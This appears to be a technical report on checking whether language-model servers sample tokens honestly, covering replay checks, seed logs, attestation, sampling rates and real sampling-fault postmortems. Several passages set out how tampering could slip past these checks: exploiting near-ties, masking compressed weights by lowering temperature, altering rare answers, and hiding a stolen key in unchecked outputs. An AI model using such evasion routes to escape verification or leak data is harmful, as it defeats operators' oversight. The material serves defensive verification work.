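| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the server wrote this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 0 |
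| Third | 3.0 | −0.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The sampler should choose the second token. An honest server would write the first token only if numerical errors shifted the difference between the first and second totals by 0.5. It would write the third only if they shifted the difference between the third and second totals by 3.0.

How suspicious these scores are depends on the model and the equipment. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed honest answers from Llama-3.1-8B on the same type of GPU, one token in 1,000 scored above 0.12 and one in 10,000 above 1.93. A score of 0.5 would be unusual there, and 3.0 very unusual. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B running in Hugging Face's software, one token in 100 from honest answers scored above 2.26.

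Rounding errors in the logits alone are unlikely to produce honest scores of 2 or more. A likelier cause is top-p filtering. If a token is at the edge of the filter, the trusted machine may keep it even though the server removed it, and if that token has a large noise value, it will win by a wide margin. The trusted machine can also remove a token that the server kept, which gives the token an infinite score. This happened to about 4 in 10,000 honest Llama tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cap the scores so that a few such tokens don't dominate the average, and they set the alarm threshold using answers from servers they trust.

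#### The inverse-transform version

With inverse-transform sampling, the trusted machine regenerates the single draw u and checks how close it is to the claimed token's slice. Karvonen and colleagues treat the numerical errors as if they had moved the draw by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The probability that the moved draw lands in token k's slice is

Φ((C_k − u) / σ) − Φ((C_(k−1) − u) / σ)

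where C_(k−1) and C_k are the ends of the slice and Φ is the normal distribution function. The score is the logarithm of this probability, plus a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero.

Suppose u is 0.54 in the toy model and σ is 0.01. The draw is one standard deviation below the boundary at 0.55, so the formula gives "mat" a probability of 84 percent and "sofa" 16 percent. The slice for "floor" starts 26 standard deviations away, so an honest server would almost never output it.

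For samplers that don't lead to a simple formula, Karvonen and colleagues suggest simulation. The trusted machine adds small random errors to the logits, runs the sampler 1,000 times with the same seed and counts how often it gets the claimed token. This works with any sampler, but 1,000 runs are too few to distinguish a token that should appear once in 10,000 runs from one that should never appear.

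### What a match is worth

A token can match even if the server used the wrong seed. The wrong seed selects token i with probability p_i, and so, independently, does the right one. The probability that both select the same token is the sum of the squared probabilities:

Σ p_i²

For the toy model, this is 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.39. One match is therefore weak evidence, but 20 matches in a row would occur by chance only about once in 150 million attempts.

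Predictable text provides far less evidence. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.995 at each step, a replay with the wrong seed picks the same token about 99 percent of the time, and a 100-token answer has a 37 percent chance of matching completely. Replaying boilerplate code or a quoted passage may therefore provide almost no evidence about the seed, although a wrong seed also can't have affected such text much.

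Karvonen and colleagues measured how often tokens matched in their experiments:

| Model | Honest server, same type of GPU and software | Honest server, least similar set-up | Wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.9% | 95% | 85% |

They report that over 98 percent of tokens match, which is correct for the two smaller models but not for every honest set-up of the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its match rate fell to 97 percent when the server used an A100 GPU and the trusted machine used a newer H200, and to 95 percent when the server used Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM.

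### Testing the replay check

Karvonen and colleagues (November 2025) generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts with all three models. Their tables list between 380,000 and 810,000 tokens per configuration, although they describe the total as about one million, which would require nearly every answer to reach the limit. The standard set-up used a temperature of 1.0, top-k of 50, top-p of 0.95 and a fixed seed. They also ran honest servers with other GPUs or software, and faulty servers each with one deliberate error, such as a wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 or compressed weights.

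#### Wrong seeds

A server with the wrong seed behaves like one whose generator an attacker has replaced, because in both cases the draws are unrelated to the logged seed. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the replay check reliably detected a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens with the two 8-billion-parameter models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, detection at the same rate was close to perfect at 100 tokens and perfect at 300.

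A stricter threshold needn't require much more text. About 0.6 percent of tokens mismatched on the honest Llama server, compared with 24 percent when the seed was wrong. If mismatches were independent, counting them over about 40 tokens would detect the wrong seed with 90 percent probability and a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

These token counts apply more to a server than to a single answer. Karvonen and colleagues drew each batch of tokens at random from all of a server's answers, so each batch mixed predictable passages with unpredictable ones. A single 300-token answer may contain few positions where the draw affected which token was chosen.

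Tampering with only a few tokens can be easier to detect than these averages suggest. If an attacker forces a token with a probability of 0.001, it will score about 6.9 (−ln 0.001) on average. Fewer than one in 100,000 honest Llama tokens had a finite score that high. The check can even detect a forced "approve" when "approve" and "reject" were equally likely, which the surprisal test misses. The honest draw would have selected "approve" half the time anyway. In the other half, the forced token scores 1.4 on average, and fewer than one in 1,000 honest Llama tokens scored that high.

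#### A small change in temperature

The check was much worse at detecting a server that sampled at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and a mixture of honest GPU set-ups for comparison, it did no better than chance even with 10,000 tokens. The server used the right noise but multiplied it by 1.1, which rarely changes which token wins. In the three-token example above, the totals become 5.22, 5.81 and 2.67, and the second token still wins. When the winner changes, the score is usually small.

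Average surprisal detected this change because a higher temperature consistently makes less likely tokens more common. When the trusted machine used the same GPU type and software as the server, the replay check also detected it, within a few thousand tokens.

#### A sampling bug

The researchers also simulated a bug that ignored the probabilities for 1 percent of tokens and picked evenly from the 2 or 32 most likely. The replay check detected both versions on Llama with modest amounts of text. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score couldn't distinguish the two-token bug from honest variation, and it was worse at detecting the 32-token bug than average surprisal was.

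The two-token bug was hard to detect because it changed so few tokens. It picks the most likely token half the time, and the buggy server still matched 99.4 percent of tokens when it ran on the same type of GPU as the trusted machine. An honest server on an A100 matched only 97 percent.

Karvonen and colleagues solved this by using only the largest scores, which gave perfect detection with 10,000 tokens. Most of the signal probably came from tokens that the filters should have removed. These made up about 31 in 10,000 tokens on the buggy server and at most 12 in 10,000 on the honest vLLM servers. An attacker who knew this could choose only tokens that pass the filters, so the result is better evidence that the check finds bugs than that it finds deliberate tampering.

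#### Matching the temperature

Compressing a model's weights makes its answers slightly more surprising to the original model, and lowering the temperature makes them less surprising. Karvonen and colleagues therefore disguised compressed versions of Llama by lowering the temperature, to 0.89 for a model with 4-bit weights and to 0.96 for one with 8-bit working memory. A test based on cross-entropy (the average surprisal) then did little better than chance, but the replay check remained accurate.

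The attack works in principle, but it worked less well on Llama than the experiment suggests. The compressed models' cross-entropy should have matched the original's 0.50, but it fell to 0.46 and 0.48. The researchers treated any score below the honest average as undetectable. A test that also flagged unusually low values could probably have caught the 4-bit model within several thousand tokens. A more careful attacker could match the average more closely, but would have to match the individual tokens to pass the replay check.

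### How much freedom the check leaves

A tampered sampler can still choose between tokens that are almost tied, because an honest server might have produced either. Rinberg and colleagues, in the March 2026 version of their paper, estimate that about 2 percent of positions are ambiguous and model each as a choice between two tokens. A 300-token answer would then have about six such positions and 2^6, or 64, acceptable versions.

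This severely limits an attacker, who may still be able to influence an outcome. If each version had an independent 1 percent chance of reaching the conclusion the attacker wants, at least one of the 64 would reach it 47 percent of the time. The attacker would have to generate many of the versions to find it, and the extra computation might expose the attack. The attacker would usually be unable to produce a forbidden word or a particular false statement.

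Rinberg and colleagues also express the sampler's remaining freedom in bits. A sampler that can write any token from a vocabulary of 150,000 has about 17 bits of choice per token. They report that the check reduces this by more than 99.5 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, to under 0.09 bits per token. The simpler estimate of two choices at 2 percent of positions gives 0.02 bits per token, which is within that limit.

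Their paper gives two different false-alarm rates for this result. The abstract gives less than 10^−2, or 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 10^−2 percent, a hundred times lower. If these are rates per token, the first would mean up to three false alarms in a 300-token answer and the second about one in every 33 answers. Elsewhere they report that about 0.1 percent of correctly sampled Qwen tokens get the worst possible score, though a second check on each token's rank may keep some of these from being flagged. It is safer for an operator to plan for the higher rate.

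The 2 percent estimate comes from ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts with more near-ties. They suggest reducing the attacker's freedom by having the server settle near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. The two machines could still disagree about whether a case is close enough for the rule to apply, but they would disagree less often.

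None of these limits applies to an attacker who merely knows the seed or chose it by seed grinding.

### Speculative decoding

Neither group tested replay on speculative decoding, which many providers use to speed up their models. In the most common version, the server accepts a token proposed by a small draft model, replaces it with one drawn from an adjusted distribution, or adds an extra token after accepting every token in a proposed batch. The trusted machine can't apply the right calculation unless it knows which of these happened.

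Karvonen and colleagues propose that the server record which case applies to each token. The trusted machine would then run both models over the finished answer and check each token under the recorded case. It should also use the seed to check the server's decision to accept or reject, since a dishonest server could record whichever case best fits its token. Each variant of speculative decoding would need its own version of the check. Batch-invariant kernels don't yet solve the problem either. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* lists support for speculative decoding as an optional goal, with the comment "this might be hard".

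### Checks that never test the draw

Customers can already replay answers from openly available models by requesting a temperature of zero, which requires no seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested five commercial services offering Llama-3.1-8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model. Some others differed more, and two of those used an older prompt format.

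This kind of test can reveal compressed weights or a wrong prompt format, but it can't check the random numbers, which have no influence at a temperature of zero. A dishonest provider could also behave correctly only when a customer requests that temperature.

Activation fingerprints have the same blind spot. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally before its logits. In Activation-DiFR, the server compresses thousands of them into a fingerprint of a few numbers, using a random projection that the trusted machine also knows. The trusted machine computes its own fingerprint from the finished text and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. The method detected 4-bit weights with as few as two tokens, far fewer than Token-DiFR needs.

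But the fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text. An attacker can force any token and then have the genuine model compute the activations, which will match perfectly. In the experiments, fingerprints from 16 tokens of Qwen3-30B-A3B were no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed at a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent, even though four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights every time.

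### Closed models

Replay requires the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model can't do it. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that such a customer also lacks the seed and any hidden instructions the provider added to the prompt. The provider can replay its own answers, but the customer then has to trust the provider's report.

Cryptographic proofs could remove this need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing secret inputs such as the weights. Some designs also cover the sampling step. In *Sable* (2026), a proof system for exact model calculations, the person checking the proof recomputes the seed and the random values. In Song's system, the provider commits in advance to its weights, sampling rule and sampling key, then proves randomly chosen parts of each response.

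Song's system is too coarse to detect most of the tampering discussed here. At its default settings, it may accept an answer in which just under half the tokens break the sampling rule. Lowering this limit to 10 percent would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation and still allow up to 30 tokens to break the rule in a 300-token answer. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the sampling, as well as providers who try different values for their own random input until they get an output they want. Proofs are already slow, taking 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

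## How would an operator combine these checks, and what would still slip through?

Suppose a service has 400 GPUs, with eight in each of its 50 servers. It uses published sampling code, logs a seed for every request and writes three million answers a day, averaging 300 tokens each. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to work out how quickly each check would raise an alarm.

### Placing the checks

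In this design, a separate seed machine computes each seed for the GPU servers from a secret key K and the request number. Every day it makes a new K from two entropy devices that work on different physical principles. Health tests continuously check the raw bits from both devices. If one device fails, the seed machine switches to the other, makes a new K and notifies the hardware engineers. The engineers should treat every answer since the last sound key as predictable, and tell users to replace any passwords the model wrote in that time. Two devices are easier to monitor than fifty, but one bad key affects all 400 GPUs.

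A gateway between users and the GPU servers numbers the requests, counts retries and writes the log, which includes a keyed tag for each seed. If the operator serves a billion answers a year with 64-bit seeds, the chance that at least two of them share a seed by accident is only about 3 percent. A single unexplained match should therefore alert the engineer on duty, who replaces K and looks for a restored snapshot or a counter that restarted. Unusual numbers of retries go to the staff who investigate misuse. If an answer decides something, such as a loan, only the first attempt should count.

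The next checks cover the code. A strong algorithm doesn't help if someone swaps the module that contains it, as You and colleagues argue. The seed machine therefore gives seeds only to servers that passed attestation in the past hour. Each server also runs known-answer tests at start-up and every hour, using draws at the edges of the range as well as ordinary ones. If either check fails, the security team disconnects the server but leaves it switched on, because a restart would erase evidence in its memory.

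Every server also runs the surprisal test on all its answers, which takes little extra computation because the server has already computed the probabilities. Alarms go to the engineers who maintain the sampling code. A compromised server could report false totals, so this test is mainly useful for catching bugs.

Finally, an isolated verification server replays 1 percent of answers, chosen at random. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the isolation can range from ordinary access controls to no network connection. One extra eight-GPU machine is enough, since 30,000 replays a day would take at most half its capacity. The security team reviews large discrepancies, withdraws the affected server and replays all 60,000 answers that server generated the previous day. This takes at most two days using the verification machine's spare capacity.

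The verification server should keep a separate total for each GPU server. It replays an answer from each one about every two and a half minutes, so a generator that ignores the logged seed should show up within minutes. Subtler faults, which Karvonen and colleagues detected with 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, would take 10 to 40 minutes to detect at their false-alarm rate of 1 percent. That rate would produce too many false alarms across 50 servers tested all day, so the operator should wait for more text. If the operator pooled the totals from all the servers, a fault that shifted the average score on just one would take about 50 times as long to detect.

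The table assumes that health tests have a false-alarm probability of about one in a million.

| Threat | Check that detects it | Data needed | Variant that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated seed | Matching tags in the seed log | One match, with 64-bit seeds | Seeds that never repeat but that an attacker can calculate |
| Ground seed | Comparing the logged seed with the one K gives, and counting retries | One request for a substituted seed | The keeper of K tries many keys, or a user rewords the prompt to get new seeds |
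| Replaced generator | Replay and attestation | 100 to 500 tokens, or one attestation | Code in an approved build that produces the right draws and copies the seeds to an attacker |
| Replaced sampler | Replay and the surprisal test | One answer if a forced token is very improbable, about 10,000 tokens if 1 percent of choices are wrong | Changes only to near-ties, or to very few answers, perhaps after a secret trigger |
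| Biased source | Adaptive proportion test | About 31,000 raw bits for a source with 55 percent 1s | Bits that a dishonest factory fixes in a later stage of the chip |
| Dead source | Repetition count test | 21 raw bits | A source that alternates between 0 and 1 |

### A sampling fault that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a sampling fault that engineers found in December 2024. Their code for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler ran some operations in 32 bits. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most likely sometimes didn't, and that token was dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

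On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), they rewrote the sampling code to fix the rounding problem and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a routine called approximate top-k. This routine finds the most likely tokens without a full sort, which saves time, and its only errors should involve very unlikely tokens. But a compiler bug made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the sampler could drop the most likely token.

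The fault definitely affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. By then, Opus 3 had run the suspect code for more than two weeks. The engineers couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too.

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small group of servers. Anthropic says the evaluations were too noisy and missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that scores only the final answer gives full marks to a model that picks a strange word and then corrects itself. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Two unrelated faults were degrading answers in the same weeks,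 so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic eventually investigated because user reports kept increasing.

Anthropic switched to an exact top-k routine, accepted a small loss of speed, and standardised some other operations on 32-bit precision. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

According to Anthropic, the Thai and Chinese characters that Karvonen and colleagues attribute to this bug came from a separate misconfiguration that gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare.

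The service described above could have caught the top-k fault quickly, but only if its operator avoided two mistakes. The first is replaying answers with the same sampling code, because a verification server with the same compiler bug might drop the same token and report a match. Anthropic's test case gave correct results on an ordinary CPU, so the verification server should apply a simple, separately written sampler to the probabilities it recomputes. The second mistake is running the surprisal test on the server's own filtered probabilities. If the faulty routine has already removed the most likely token, the remaining probabilities will add up to 1 and the chosen tokens will look normal.

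### Later incidents

The next known sampling fault at a large provider was in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the model to tokens that fit a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model normally processes, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions, and the team had not seen a problem in its own use of Codex or in its main product statistics. The team had improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware it ran on. If 0.25 percent of answers in the 400-GPU service had such a fault, about 75 of the answers replayed each day would have it.

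A news summary, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, describes a rarer fault in the Chinese company's GLM-5 models. Users reported garbled and repetitive answers that engineers couldn't reproduce under ordinary conditions. Under a simulated heavy load, the fault appeared in three to five requests per 10,000. The cause was a conflict over cached intermediate results, so the sampler may have been working correctly. Zhipu now monitors how many proposed tokens the model accepts during speculative decoding. The system stops an answer if the acceptance rate is very low, which suggests garbling, or unusually high, which suggests repetition. The check adds almost no overhead because the server already has these numbers.

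Replay wouldn't have detected the problems in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers March and April 2026. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning, a second contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a third added an instruction to be brief. All three took effect before sampling, so a replay from the logged prompt and settings would have matched the original output. Internal use and evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first, and user reports led engineers to the causes.

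An operator should attach the request number to every user report and replay the reported answer automatically. Engineers would then learn whether the tokens matched without reading the conversation. But users report answers that look wrong, so they are unlikely to report one that an attacker has made plausible to get a loan approved.

### Telling a bug from an attack

A bug and an attack can produce identical token statistics. If a sampler drops the most likely token in 1 percent of cases, the surprisal test gives the same result whether the cause was accidental or deliberate, so the operator needs other evidence to tell which it was.

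Operators can help distinguish bugs from attacks by checking which machines produced the altered answers and which customers received them. Bugs tend to occur on particular hardware or software versions, or under particular loads. OpenAI (2024) traced a burst of nonsensical answers that February to GPU routines that gave incorrect results in certain configurations. Altered answers look more like an attack if they come from many kinds of server but are concentrated on one customer, or on decisions that benefit one person. An attacker could disguise this pattern by tampering only on one type of GPU, or by altering some unimportant answers as well.

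Attestation also helps by showing whether a server's code has changed since it was approved. If it hasn't, the operator can try to reproduce the fault on a clean machine, though a failure to reproduce it proves little. The top-k bug changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, and malicious code that hides from investigators might behave the same way. Even if engineers can reproduce a fault from approved source code, an insider may have introduced it deliberately and made it look like a mistake.

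In both cases, the operator should therefore start by withdrawing the server, preserving its memory and disk, and replaying its recent answers. Rinberg and colleagues consider it an advantage that nearly the same equipment can find both bugs and attacks. But staff who have traced twenty alarms to bugs may assume that the next one is a bug too. The security team should keep each case open until someone has found the faulty code and checked who changed it and why.

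### Rare tampering

A random sample works well against a fault that affects many answers, but an attacker may alter very few. If a share r of answers is altered and the operator replays a share f, the chance of replaying at least one altered answer among N is

1 − (1 − rf)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−rfN)

If an operator replays a random fraction r of answers and an attacker alters a fraction f, the service must produce N ≈ 3 / (rf) answers for the operator to have a 95 percent chance of replaying at least one altered answer. If the attacker alters one answer in 100,000 and the operator replays 1 percent, N is 30 million, or ten days of the service's output. By then the operator will have replayed 300,000 answers, and the attacker will have altered about 300.

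If the operator replays a fraction f of answers, an attacker can alter about 3 / f of them before the chance of being caught reaches 95 percent. At 1 percent, that is about 300 altered answers, however rare the tampering is. An attacker who alters one answer in a million just takes longer to get there. Replaying 10 percent would reduce the number to 30 and require up to five extra servers. An attacker who needs only one altered answer has a 99 percent chance of escaping a 1 percent sample. The operator should therefore replay every answer used to make an important decision and sample the rest at random.

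These figures hold only if replay always recognises an altered answer. If it recognises only half, the operator needs 60 million answers. False alarms are a bigger practical problem. About three of the 300,000 replayed answers should contain real tampering, but a false-alarm rate of one token in 10,000 would also flag about 9,000 honest answers. To expect no more than one false alarm, the operator would need a rate of about one in 90 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues collected about a million tokens per configuration, far too few to measure a rate that low.

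The operator can reduce false alarms by replaying each flagged answer again with different batch sizes and GPU types, and dismissing the flag if any honest set-up produces the same tokens. However, this check also misses tampering that looks like a near-tie. For the most important requests, it may be worth using batch-invariant kernels on matching hardware, where one mismatched token is enough to raise an alarm.

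### Choosing what to replay

An attacker who can predict which answers the operator will replay can avoid detection by altering only the others. Replaying every hundredth answer would then catch nothing, however long the check ran. A random choice is just as predictable if the attacker knows the seed. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume that attackers can neither predict which answer will be sampled next nor change its chance of selection, which requires the monitor to have its own trustworthy source of randomness.

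That source shouldn't also supply the service's seeds, because a single failure could then make the draws predictable and the monitor useless. But the monitor doesn't need much randomness. Fifty rolls of an ordinary die give 129 bits, enough for a secret selection key. The verification server can use this key to hash each new log entry into a number between 0 and 1, and replay the answer if the number is below 0.01. The server makes this choice after the answer is logged, and the GPU servers never see the key.

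The operator should also count the selected answers. On a normal day there will be 30,000, give or take about 170, so a count of 29,000 would be a clear sign of trouble. A normal count doesn't show that the choice was unpredictable, since replaying every hundredth answer would also give 30,000.

An attacker might instead create answers that the verification server can't process, perhaps by using an unsupported feature or making the replay time out. If the server skips these answers, it won't detect any tampering in them. It should count each one as a failed check until someone finds out why it couldn't be processed.

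The log needs similar protection. Rinberg and colleagues assume a tamper-evident log in which every answer is paired with a request. The operator can make later edits detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next one and regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party. A compromised gateway could still log one answer and send the user another. To look for this, the operator can send requests from ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers received with those logged.

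The operator also can't simply trust the verification server, since a compromised one could report that everything matches. The operator can test it by secretly adding altered answers to its workload. If the server catches all 300 altered answers in a test, the operator can be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 99 percent of alterations of that kind. Other kinds of alteration need their own tests.

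Customers may distrust the operator as well. An outside auditor can ask the operator to publish a hash of the day's log, and only then choose the sample with dice or a public beacon. By then the operator can't change the altered answers or steer the sample away from them.

### Proofs, bounds and silence

Some of these checks rest on a proof that covers every case as long as its assumptions hold. If K is random and secret, no outsider can feasibly predict the seeds calculated from it. If the attestation hardware can be trusted, a valid signature shows that the server loaded the approved code.

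Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much a thief can hide in an answer that passes the replay check. If the check leaves b bits of choice in an answer, a receiver can recover an n-bit secret from it with probability at most about 2^b / 2^n. At 0.09 bits per token, a 300-token answer leaves 27 bits, so a thief would need at least ten answers to leak a 256-bit key.

The limit applies only to answers that the operator checks. If the operator replays 1 percent of answers, the thief could hide the whole key in one long answer and have a 99 percent chance of avoiding a check. Checking a sample works much better against the theft of a large model, which takes a huge number of answers. For a one-terabyte model, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that verification would increase the minimum time for an undetected theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

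If 300,000 random replays reveal no tampering, that alone lets the operator say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one answer in 100,000 was altered in a way that replay can detect. More clean days lower the bound on the rate of altered answers, but not the bound on their number. About 300 answers could have been altered out of three million after one clean day, or out of 30 million after ten. The surprisal and uniformity tests instead bound the size of an average shift, so they provide little evidence about whether a few answers were altered. The seed log bounds how often seeds repeat.

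Health tests, known-answer tests, benchmarks and user reports offer weaker assurance. If they find no problem, the operator learns only that the failures they can detect probably haven't happened. In Anthropic's case, the benchmarks did not clearly show a problem while the sampler was dropping the most likely token.

None of these checks can detect someone who has copied K and uses it only to predict the draws. Making a new K each day limits the damage to one day's answers, if the thief can't copy the next key too. But the verification server needs old seeds to replay old answers, and a thief could steal any key or seed that the operator keeps for this purpose.
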